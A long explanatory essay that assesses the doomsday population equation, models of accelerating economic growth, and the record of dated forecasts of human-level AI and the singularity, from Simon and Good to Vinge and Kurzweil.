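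To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to be copied from one another. The equation that fitted best was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / T^0.99

where T is the number of years left until 2026.87. They had let the data determine the exponent, which came out at 0.990 ± 0.009. An exponent of exactly 1 would correspond to dN/dt = aN². The estimates typically differed from the equation by about 7%.

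The 0.87 means mid-November, but two decimal places narrow the date only to a span of about four days, and the stated error of 5.5 years in either direction covers about 4,000 days. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, explained the choice of day to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*: "November 13 is von Foerster's birthday. It was a joke."

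The paper presented the extrapolation as safe because it went only 4% beyond the last observation. That is true in years, since 68 is about 4% of 1958, but it is badly misleading as a measure of population growth. According to the equation, the population had multiplied by about 29 in the 1,960 years up to 1960 and would multiply by about 34 in the next 65 years.

### Thirty years ahead of the curve

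The table compares the equation's values with the World Bank's *Population, Total for World*.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Actual relative to equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 8% higher |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.06 | 13% higher |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.30 | 5% higher |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.16 | 10% lower |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.85 | 70% lower |
| 2025 | 96.3 | 8.22 | 91% lower |

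The world had more people than the equation predicted until about 1994. "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", Stuart Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* (listed in his *Papers on World Population*), therefore had an accurate title, but growth had already slowed. In the late 1960s the population was growing by about 2.1% a year, compared with the equation's 1.7%. Actual growth fell below the equation's rate in about 1974, and by 1987 it was 1.8%, compared with the equation's 2.5%. The lead built up earlier kept the population above the prediction for about twenty years after 1974, so anyone who checked only the totals noticed the slowdown late.

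By 2010, the data clearly no longer supported the model. Willms showed this in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* by adding the data since 1960. The model could not have held until the predicted date anyway. Under its equation, each doubling takes about half the time left before that date, so in January 2026 the population would have needed to double in about five months, less time than a pregnancy takes.

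### Did they mean it?

When the date arrived, *Science* published a reflection on the paper by Javier Birchenall, titled "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". Luis Rocha's *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) credits Birchenall with recovering the paper's innovation in modelling, its successes and its eventual failure, but complains that the article missed the joke. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, says the date was a provocation, meant to show that a model of a stable population was hopeless and that people should act before the planet's limits did it for them. He also thinks von Foerster's larger point was that systems that adapt cannot be predicted from past data.

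The paper supports most of this. Its subtitle says that the population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it had for two millennia. It calculates that the first human lived 200 billion years ago, far more than any estimate of the age of the universe. It also proposes a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for holding the population steady by cutting the average family to just over two children. But it expresses "considerable confidence" that technology will keep pace with population for at least three more generations, and it does not warn readers against extrapolation.

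Von Foerster never revealed the joke either. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, reports that von Foerster had trained as a magician and that he defended the paper when readers criticised it. He sent *Science* a withering reply to one letter, then had to rewrite it quickly when he learned that the letter was a joke. A draft of the paper said humanity would "choke" to death, which was changed to "squeezed to death" in print.

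The paper was correct as a conditional statement, but its condition did not hold. As a plain forecast, it counts as a miss, even though its margin of error runs until the spring of 2032, because that margin assumes the equation is right.

### More people, more ideas, more people

Von Foerster and his colleagues had a loose story about coalitions. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a proper mechanism, which connects population with technology. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, reasons as follows:

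1. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions.
2. Inventing something costs the same however many people use it. Technology therefore improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population, p. Kremer writes the rate as gp, where g is each person's research productivity.
3. For most of history, better technology led to more people rather than richer people. Families grew until income per person was back at its old level.
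4. The population's growth rate is therefore proportional to technology's growth rate, and so to the size of the population.

In symbols, dp/dt = [g/(1 − α)]p², where α measures how much output extra workers add on a fixed amount of land. This is the hyperbolic equation again, with g and α determining the constant a.

Kremer tested the equation on population estimates going back a million years and found that annual population growth rose by about half a percentage point for each additional billion people. In 1700 there were 0.6 billion people and the population was growing by 0.33% a year. In 1900 there were 1.6 billion, and it was growing by 0.83%. Dividing growth by population gives a little over 0.5 percentage points per billion people in both years. The latest World Bank figures, 0.9% growth with 8.1 billion people, give about 0.1.

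Ideas cross borders, so large countries do not necessarily innovate faster than small ones such as Belgium, which has access to inventions from everywhere. Kremer therefore also compared societies that had no contact with one another, and found that technology changed faster in those with larger initial populations.

The third step stopped being true. In Kremer's fuller model, families can grow only so fast, while technology improves faster and faster as the population rises, so technology eventually gets ahead and people become richer. At low incomes, extra money helps more children survive, but at high incomes it tends to reduce births, since parents' time is worth more, women have better-paid alternatives and education becomes more important. The wealth created by the loop therefore ends it. Kremer's data ran to 1990 and already showed the slowdown, so he was explaining it after the fact.

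Better control over births mattered too. In November 1960 a woman in Nova Scotia wrote to von Foerster that if women could have only the children they wanted, the problem "would soon be regulated". MacEachern found the letter in von Foerster's papers. Her prediction was more accurate than the equation's. The world's birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, according to Shendruk's *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026). The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts fertility at 2.25 births per woman, which is about what the "peoplo-stat" was supposed to achieve, although nobody built one. IISD's *Global population to peak this century* reports that the UN expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

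Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children." This criticism is true of the equation but unfair to the paper, which recommends that people choose to have fewer children.

### Alexander's cancelled singularity

Scott Alexander, the blogger who graded the surveys of AI researchers, extended this argument from population to the economy. His *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) plots how long the world economy took to double at different times in history. The doubling time shrank for thousands of years, on a trend that would have reached zero in the early 21st century, but it stopped shrinking around 1960.

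Alexander explains this with Kremer's loop, in which wealth produced food, food produced people, and some of the people became inventors. Once richer families stopped having more children, the extra wealth went into machines. Machines made each worker more productive, but, as he puts it, "tractors can't invent things". The number of potential inventors no longer grew with the economy, so growth stopped accelerating.

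AI could restore the missing link between money and the number of researchers. If a program can do research, money can buy more researchers directly, and their discoveries make more money to buy further copies. Alexander thinks this would bring back hyperbolic growth even if the programs were not much cleverer than people, provided that spending more money bought more research. His version requires less than I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines must design a better one, because it needs only more machines. He expects the process to hit another bottleneck eventually.

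Alexander's date for the break is less convincing. He writes that population left its hyperbolic path in 1961, but the population grew faster than von Foerster's curve for most of the 1960s and stayed above it for three decades. He also says economic growth has been a constant 2% a year since 1960, but the world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, or about 3.7% growth a year.

A reader pointed out that the graph's horizontal axis shows the number of years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which spreads out the most recent points and makes the break look larger. When the reader measured from 2050 or 2100 instead, a straight line passed close to all the points. A reply linked to a version by the researcher Paul Christiano, whose ideas Alexander was mostly drawing on. That version plots growth against the size of the economy, so it needs no reference year, and it shows the same pattern.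 The slowdown is therefore probably real, but the graph can't date it to a single year.

### An economy that explodes in 2047

The most careful work of this kind is David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know whether growth might accelerate again. Roodman uses estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Over that period it rose from $1.6 billion to about $74 trillion in 1990 dollars.

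Roodman's model lets the growth rate rise with the size of the economy and adds random shocks, so a plague or an early invention can change the course of later growth. Roodman (2020) estimates in the accompanying technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, that the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy raised to the power 0.55. Each doubling of the economy multiplies its growth rate by about 1.5, compared with 2 in the simple hyperbola. Any power above zero still makes the economy infinite at a finite date.

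He then ran the model thousands of times. In one simulated history the economy explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it still has not exploded by 5000 CE. Starting from the actual figure for 2019, he estimates a median explosion date of 2047, with a 95% confidence range for that median of 16 years either way. In the model, the probability that the economy never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

That last number is not credible, and Roodman does not believe it either. He had hoped that adding randomness would make infinity possible rather than inevitable, but it made almost no difference. The range of 16 years shows only how precisely the data determine the median. It leaves out the random shocks that could bring an explosion forward or delay it, and the chance that the model has the wrong form. Some evidence suggests that it does, since growth in the 19th century was much faster than the model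 predicts from earlier data, and growth since 1990 has been slower than it predicts.

The acceleration comes from letting the economy invest in technology. Roodman illustrates this with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit a year. Over a generation it adds one unit to each. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. In the next generation it adds 4 units to each, taking them from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. One generation later, output is 1,764. Output becomes enormous but stays finite, because each step takes a generation. Roodman makes the same point about the real economy, where new ideas take time to spread.

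When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, a collapse followed the explosion. He concludes that the economy's long-run path is unstable, and that if the old pattern continues, "some sort of economic explosion" will happen again, most plausibly through AI.

### Will the cause persist?

A curve that fits the past very well can still be useless as a forecast if the process that produced it stops. Von Foerster's equation treats *a* as a constant. Kremer's version shows that *a* depended on families having more children when their incomes rose, and no one could tell from the fit how long they would keep doing so.

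In 1960, a forecaster who looked at how families had changed in the richest countries would have had good reason to doubt the curve, but averaging over the whole world concealed that change. Roodman notes that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, and Alexander points out that Britain had left the hyperbolic path by about 1900.

The fit is also weaker evidence than it looks. For the year 1, von Foerster's equation gives about 95 million people, while Kremer's table has 170 million. Roodman quotes the population historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones as saying "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky… Well, not often." His own series is not independent of theirs, because early output is mostly estimated by multiplying population by a fixed income, since most people lived close to subsistence before 1800.

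Different equations can also describe much the same history. The economist Robin Hanson modelled two million years of output as a sum of exponential curves, one each for toolmaking, farming and industry. He expects a further phase in which the economy doubles within days, but none of his curves reaches infinity. In the demographer Ronald Lee's equations, growth accelerates for ever without reaching a singularity. Of the three models, only the hyperbola gives a date, because its mathematical form makes it reach infinity at a finite time.

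Roodman replies that steady growth is an extrapolation too. The standard economic model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, predicts constant growth only because it assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever people spend on research. Expecting 2% or 3% a year forever relies on about two centuries of data, while Roodman uses twelve thousand years. This is a good argument against dismissing another acceleration, but it does not help much with the date. If AI does restart the loop, the timing will depend on when programs can replace human researchers, and the growth record before 2019 contains almost no information about that.

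His median date of 2047 and the early end of its confidence range, 2031, are both still ahead. His forecast can be checked before 2047, because on the curve he fitted, gross world product reaches $500 trillion in 2037. To reach that level, the world economy would have to grow by an average of about 11.2% a year from 2019, about three times as fast as it did from 2000 to 2019.

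## Which singularity dates have passed, and do the wrong ones share a pattern?

Roodman's date is still ahead, but many others have passed. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) counted 15 forecasts of human-level AI whose dates had passed, and more have passed since. A popular explanation for the wrong dates is that forecasters want the technology to arrive in time to save them from death. Another is that they choose a date close enough to interest people but too distant for anyone to check during their careers. But some of the most quoted forecasts look different in their original texts.

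### Simon, Good, Minsky and Yudkowsky

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date the prediction to 1965, when it appeared in a book, which moves the deadline from 1980 to 1985. Machines could not do all human work by either date.

Muehlhauser quotes the rest of the passage, which is less extreme. Simon expected comparative advantage to determine how people and machines divided the work. Suppose a machine does bookkeeping 100 times as fast as a person and repairs engines twice as fast. If machines are scarce, a company gains most by using them all for bookkeeping and having people repair the engines, even though machines are faster at both. Simon thought people would keep work that involved rough surroundings, some unusual problems or dealing with others face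 to face. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, treats Simon's paper as a vision of how people and machines would share work in the late twentieth century.

Simon did not expect a singularity either. In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Simon (1966) gave $14,000 as the likely average income in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006. Doubling in twenty years takes growth of about 3.5% a year, which is ordinary. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was talking about human-level AI. But comparative advantage only affects which jobs employers give to machines, not whether Simon was right about what machines would be *able* to do. His claim about that was wrong in 1980 and would still be wrong in 2026.

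I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, gave four different forecasts in eleven years. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until sometime between 1972 and 1989. He was assuming that it would happen within a century, which he thought likely. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978 and estimated the cost at about $50 million to $5 billion. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, and in 1970 he moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

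Good based the 1962 guess on evolution, which took billions of years to produce a human baby but only about a million of those years in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more, and one with the intelligence of the baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a better one. Programs later learned to write essays and prove theorems without anyone first building a machine with a lizard's intelligence.

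Good predicted the design much better than the date. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's language models are very large artificial neural networks. In a passage reproduced on organism.earth, he reasoned that such a machine would probably have to do a great many things at once, even if its parts worked a million times faster than the brain's. The chips that run language models do a great many calculations at once.

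In 1961 Marvin Minsky wrote that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. He died in 2016, but the word "may" makes this forecast too vague to grade. His 1967 forecast that researchers would largely solve AI within a generation was firmer. If a generation is 30 years, it expired in 1997.

Minsky probably did not make the most extreme forecast attributed to him. In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that in three to eight years a machine would have "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and it would educate itself to genius level within a few months. Minsky denied saying this, wrote a long rebuttal, and later said that the reporter, Brad Darrach, had made it up.

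Other evidence supports him. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot Shakey, recalled that Darrach described watching it hurry from office to office, although the team had never given him a demonstration. Darrach also wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months, but it could barely manage a straight corridor. He even got Turing's first name wrong, giving it as Ronald. Minsky may still have said something similar, since he had been very optimistic three years earlier, but the source is too unreliable to hold the quotation against him.

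Minsky remembered agreeing with John McCarthy that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest version of this estimate that Muehlhauser found is from 1977, when McCarthy said "five to 500 years". That range, 1982 to 2477, may well be right but is too wide to be of much use for planning.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made his early forecasts as a teenager or soon afterwards. He guessed that the singularity would come between about 2008 and 2015, then widened the range to 2005 to 2020 so that anything outside it seemed unlikely. He also had a target date of 2005, which he thought he had a reasonable chance of meeting with $100 million a year. He has since told readers to treat everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. The forecast still counts as a miss, though he admitted the error more openly than most forecasters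 do.

The table uses the middle of a range to calculate the wait and the forecaster's age, but the whole range to grade the forecast.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Years ahead | Age at that date | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | Really useful artificial brain | 1972–1989 | About 20 | 63 | Missed |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines able to do any human work | By 1980 | 20 | 64 | Missed |
| Good, 1962 | Intelligence explosion | 1978 | 16 | 62 | Missed |
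| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not by 2000 | 35 | 84 | Did not happen by then |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI largely solved | Within a generation, or about 1997 | 30 | 70 | Missed |
| Good, 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | 24 | 78 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, late 1990s | Singularity | 2005–2020 | About 15 | 33 | Missed |

Good's 1965 forecast gave only a probability, so it can't be called simply wrong. But he put the chance above one half, so its Brier score is worse than that of a 50% forecast.

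### Moravec's price for a brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to calculate the date. He estimated how much computing the brain does, then extrapolated the falling price of computing to find when a machine that powerful would become affordable.

He started with the retina, the layer at the back of the eye, because researchers knew fairly well what it did. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, compared it with computer programs that detect edges and motion:

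1. The retina sends signals along about a million nerve fibres, each reporting an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a million detections take 100 million instructions.
3. The retina does this about ten times a second, which makes a billion instructions a second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 trillion instructions a second.

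In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion. He later switched to scaling by volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. For his first estimate, in the early 1970s, he counted switching operations in the brain and got about one trillion.

Moravec's own round numbers illustrate the second half of his method. In the 1970s a computer that did a million operations a second cost about a million dollars. To get 10 trillion a second for $1,000, engineers had to make computers 10 million times faster and 1,000 times cheaper, a combined improvement of 10¹⁰. Moravec had found in 1974 that the cost of transistors was falling a hundredfold each decade, or tenfold every five years. At that rate, ten tenfold improvements would take 50 years, from 1975 to 2025.

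Under this method, even a large error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the date only a little. If the brain needs 100 times as much computing as Moravec thought, the price of computing has to fall another hundredfold, which takes ten years. His estimate rose a hundredfold between the early 1970s and 1998.

His dates moved further than that, mainly because he changed his mind about who would pay. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls thinking in 1974 that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach the required power in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he expected it to take about 20 years, if people worked as hard as they did in the weapons laboratories. Neither project happened, so neither forecast was really tested. In the 1980s he stopped assuming a special effort and extended the price trend instead.

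### Did he predict humanlike machines by 2010?

Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain's computing power before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would by 2030. In 2021 Yudkowsky cited this as a failed forecast of human-level AI in about 2010. Several readers objected that Moravec's sentence was only about hardware. One pointed to a section headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028, and another to a passage about robots that would work alongside people in half a century and reason far better than humans.

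Moravec did sometimes treat the two events as one. His 2004 account promises to explain how his expectations for "human level robotic intelligence" changed, then gives dates for hardware. But the dates it gives for cheap computers are 2020 to 2030, not 2010. (It also remembers the 1988 price as $10,000 instead of $1,000.)

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argues that AI improves at the pace at which its researchers get faster hardware. Cheap machines mattered to him because most researchers could not use expensive ones. From about 1970 to 1990, the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions a second, while the price of that much power fell from about a million dollars to tens of thousands. He predicts that cheap machines will have the necessary power in the 2020s. In the opening summary of his *Rise of the Robots*, robot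 brains start to rival human intelligence only by 2050, which leaves at least twenty years for development after the hardware arrives.

The readers who defended Moravec have the better case. He forecast the hardware for 2010 and humanlike machines for between 2028 and 2050, so his forecast of intelligence is still open. His hardware forecast was correct. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second, and since about 2020 graphics cards costing a few hundred dollars have exceeded that speed.

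Yudkowsky's more important objection, which does not depend on the date, is that the price of computing is only one of three things a forecaster needs to know. The others are how quickly researchers will learn to build AI and how much computing it will take for people who know that much, and nobody can graph either. Nobody expected intelligence to appear as soon as computers could draw 20 watts, though the brain runs on about that much. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that Vinge, who had also relied on hardware trends, admitted in 2003 that hardware alone would not be sufficient.

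Moravec's defenders reply that the computing power used in AI has grown far more than the number of researchers, so it probably explains much of the progress. They also ask which other method did better, and so far the answer is not obvious. Simon relied on his expert judgement and gave 1980, while Moravec's hardware date for cheap machines fell in the decade when language models became able to converse. But matching the brain's speed was not enough to produce those models, because companies also had to train them, which took much more computing than running them.

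### Thirty years away, or just before death

Platt's law, that AI is always about thirty years away, comes from a remark in Vinge's 1993 paper. *How's that Singularity coming along?* (2006) quotes the remark. Vinge had just forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years when he mentioned that the writer Charles Platt had heard enthusiasts "making claims like this for the last thirty years". According to Vinge, Platt was complaining that such claims had a long record of failure. Others later turned the complaint into a rule about how far ahead forecasters look. A 2020 report for Open Philanthropy gave a median forecast of 2050, exactly thirty years ahead.

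The other supposed pattern comes from a 1993 talk by Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Some of her colleagues hoped to avoid death by copying their minds into computers. Maes collected predictions of when this would become possible and compared them with the years the forecasters would turn seventy. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the dates matched for every forecaster. Maes did not publish the talk or keep the data.

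Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named the idea the Maes-Garreau law after her and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope among enthusiasts for other technologies. *The Maes-Garreau Point*, an essay on Kelly's blog The Technium, defines the point as the latest date a prediction can come true within the forecaster's lifetime. The law is that most favourable predictions about technology fall before that point. Kelly suggests an innocent reason, that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death.

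Kelly's own data barely support the law. He found that in half of the cases, forecasters expected the singularity before they died, but he assumed they would live to 100. His list also reduced complicated forecasts to single years. It gave Yudkowsky's date as 2005, which was the low end of his range, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's as 2004, though Bostrom had spread his probability over the whole century and beyond.

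The law is also easy to confuse with the weaker claim that people forecast AI within their own lifetimes. A 35-year-old who expects to live to 80 has 45 years left, so a forecast of AI in 20 or 30 years fits that claim whatever the reason for it. Under the law, people put the date *just before* their death, so older forecasters should expect shorter waits than younger ones. Good's dates moved the other way, from 16 years ahead at age 45 to 24 years ahead at 53, and Yudkowsky's range ended when he was about 41, long before he could expect to die.

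### What 95 forecasts show

Armstrong and Sotala tested both ideas on 257 statements made about AI since 1950. Of the 95 that included a date for human-level AI, 62 came from experts and 33 from journalists, writers and other non-experts.

Of the 55 forecasts for which the forecaster's date of death could be estimated, only 12, or 22%, put AI within five years of that date in either direction. That window covers 11 calendar years, so 22% would fall inside it by chance if the gaps between the predicted date of AI and the forecaster's death were spread evenly over 50 years. The data are therefore evidence against the Maes-Garreau law in its strong form.

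Armstrong and Sotala found more support for a constant waiting time, although it was nearer twenty years than Platt's thirty. Experts placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead in 21 of 62 forecasts (34%), and non-experts did so in 13 of 33 (39%). The 15 failed forecasts were distributed similarly. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise had brought no visible benefit. This did not surprise them, because experts do best at repeated tasks with quick feedback, and most people who forecast human-level AI never find out whether they were right.

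However, their method handles ranges poorly. If a forecaster gave a range, Armstrong took the middle year and rounded down. This turns Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 into 2017, so a list of failures updated now would include a forecast that has not yet expired. The rule can also create the pattern the method is meant to detect. Vinge's range ran from 12 to 37 years ahead, but its middle is 24 years ahead, inside the popular band. Armstrong also had to decide case by case how to read forecasts such as "within forty years", which is 40 years ahead if read as a deadline and 20 if read as a range that starts immediately.

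The comparison with failed forecasts is weak too. A forecast could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, which excludes any forecast made after 1962 that looked 50 years ahead. Only 15 forecasts remain, so a resemblance between their graph and the others means little. And non-experts may give the same dates as experts because journalists ask experts.

Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts from the collection by who had made them and found that 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists (5), futurists who knew one another from mailing lists in the 1990s (18), and people whom one interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012 (23). People who talk to one another often copy one another's dates, so a cluster may show only what one circle believed. When AI Impacts graphed the individual forecasts, a reader put the typical wait in those made since 1994 at about 35 years.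 Both findings can be true, since 16 to 25 years can be the most common choice even if more than half of the forecasts look further ahead. The expected wait can also change between surveys. The median researcher expected machines to do every task in 45 years when asked in 2016 and in 24 years when asked in 2023.

Predicting the same wait year after year can be rational. An atom of promethium-145 has about a 4% chance of decaying each year, however long it has already lasted, so its expected wait is always about 25 years. Someone who thought AI depended on a lucky discovery could reasonably have said "25 years" in 1960 and again in 1985. But if the chance had been 4% a year since 1960, the probability of still waiting in 2026 would be only about 7%. The forecasters may have been unlucky, but it is much more likely that the early chances were far lower than they thought.

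### Were most early researchers so optimistic?

Muehlhauser places the peak of the optimism between 1956 and 1973, but finds that later writers often exaggerate it. Most early AI papers contain no prediction of when human-level machines would arrive, and people who expected them soon had more reason to publish a date than people who didn't.

Some well-informed people were openly doubtful. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, said in 1961 that computers good at recognising patterns or translating might have to be a different type of machine, in which no single part had an easily described function. In 1963 he wrote that the possibility of machines taking over was "a long way in the future". At the 1961 discussion, Minsky bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, who later led the committee that criticised machine translation,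 asked, "Will I live so long?"

In the first known survey, in 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50. The most optimistic group was a minority even near the peak of early optimism about AI. The largest group has so far been right, since the 50 years ended in 2022 without such a machine.

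After 1973 the early failures made researchers cautious. The collection contains only three individual forecasts from between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the computer scientist David Waltz, and all three extended trends in computing power. A second wave of enthusiasm in the early 1980s was mostly about selling programs that imitated specialists in one narrow field. A few famous people promised human-level AI in the first fifteen years after 1956, and a new group of futurists took up the subject in the 1990s. The claim that experts have promised it every few years since 1956 is therefore mostly false.

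### Steady work and new ideas

Armstrong and Sotala offer another explanation, which does not depend on the forecasters' psychology. They distinguish "grind", progress that comes from labour and money, from "insight", progress that needs an unexpected idea. People can forecast grind fairly well. Video game publishers often miss their release dates, but rarely by decades, even though games require plenty of creative work. The falling price of computing is the extreme case of grind, because the work of thousands of engineers averages out to a smooth curve. Forecasting AI from that curve is sound only if the forecaster can show that building AI takes no new insights, and most forecasters who used this method did not try to show that.

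Armstrong and Sotala's example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians seldom guess when someone will solve such a problem, but Armstrong and Sotala thought its age hinted that a proof was not close. Someone who assumed in 2012 that it would stay open for another 153 years, as long as it already had, would have predicted a proof in 2165. It was proved in November 2026, with the help of AI. In 2023, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem of this kind by itself until 2050.

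The proof supports their view that it is hard to predict when insights will come, but it also suggests that finding them could become more like steady work. If programs can find new ideas, a company can pay for more computing and make more attempts. This should work best on problems like the Riemann hypothesis, where everyone knows exactly what needs proving and a computer can check the answer. Human-level AI is harder to forecast because, as Armstrong and Sotala point out, nobody knows which insights are missing.

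## Can the singularity dates that remain open still be met?

The two best-known singularity forecasts have not expired. Vernor Vinge's range runs to the end of 2030, and Ray Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. Both men based their forecasts on the steady improvement of computer hardware. By late 2026, AI companies had begun to produce more direct evidence by measuring how much of their own research AI could do.

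### Vinge's two deadlines

Vinge presented his forecast at a NASA symposium in March 1993. He described four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, computer networks that become intelligent, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend heavily on hardware, so he based his date largely on its steady progress. He mentioned a 1992 workshop where most participants agreed with Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain's power in 10 to 40 years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the computers of the time might be ten billion times less powerful than a brain. Vinge also expected many false starts with the software, so he thought human-level machines would arrive only after hardware had become considerably more powerful than a brain.

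Vinge expected hardware to start levelling off in the early 2000s if the singularity was not going to happen. In September 2005 a reader of the economist John Quiggin's blog post *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005) saw clear signs of this. Intel's fastest processor ran at 3.8 gigahertz, only 26% faster than its best two years earlier. But manufacturers were starting to put several processors on each chip instead. This did little for many ordinary programs, but AI kept benefiting because neural networks consist largely of calculations that can run at the same time.

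One of Vinge's two deadlines, the range of 2005 to 2030, is still open. The other, "within thirty years," passed in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, which was well short of superhuman. In the main text, Vinge predicted that superhuman intelligence would be created by then, and it was not. In the abstract he predicted only "the technological means" to create it, so a defender could argue that the means existed by then and nobody had used them properly.

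The range is also easier to satisfy than it looks if superhuman intelligence is defined generously. Vinge wrote that somebody with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test, so by that definition close links between people and computers had produced superhuman intelligence before he finished the paper. He clearly meant something stronger, because he expected progress to become much faster once greater-than-human intelligence was driving it. A fair test is therefore whether something smarter than people is doing the research.

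### What Kurzweil's dates measure

Kurzweil's theory, which he calls the law of accelerating returns, is that technology improves exponentially because engineers use each generation of it to build the next, as chip designers do with computers. In his theory, the percentage rate of improvement also rises over time. A review on the website Fourmilab describes the computing trend in his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, as exponential growth whose exponent also grows exponentially. When one kind of hardware reaches its limits, Kurzweil expects another to take over.

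Tyler Emerson defended the theory in the comments on Quiggin's *Singularity draft review* (2005). He pointed out that computing had improved exponentially for 100 years through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and that Kurzweil expected carbon nanotubes to be the sixth. Another reader, abb1, asked why anyone who admits that the trend must end should trust it for the next thirty years. Emerson replied that the physical limits are extremely remote, since by one estimate a kilogram of matter could perform about 10⁵⁰ calculations a second. Remote limits leave plenty of room for improvement, but they do not show that engineers will keep improving computers on schedule. Nanotubes have not replaced silicon, though computing has become far cheaper since 2005.

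*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's repeated claim that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". He separately predicts that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI.

According to Fourmilab, Kurzweil expected that by around 2020, $1,000 would buy computing power equal to a human brain's. For $1,000 to buy a billion times as much by 2045, computing per dollar would have to double about 30 times in 25 years, or once every ten months. At one doubling a year, it would take until 2050.

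In 2024 Kurzweil published a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, and kept both dates. That year he told the *Guardian* that people would expand intelligence "a millionfold by 2045", which takes only 20 doublings and is a thousandth of the gain he had predicted earlier. Nobody has defined a unit for measuring whether a person's intelligence has doubled, so neither figure is much use for grading the forecast. *Reinventing Humanity* (Kurzweil, 2006) describes the singularity differently, as a world without illness where people live as long as they choose. Medicine could achieve that long before or long after any merger with machines.

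Kurzweil's 2029 date has at least stayed fixed. In *How's that Singularity coming along?*, the blogger Jed Hartman noted in 2006 that Kurzweil was still promising human-level AI within about 25 years, 13 years after Vinge wrote "within thirty years". Hartman found no particular flaw in Kurzweil's argument, but doubted it because enthusiasts had made such claims for so long. He suggested checking in ten years whether Kurzweil still thought 2029 was on target.

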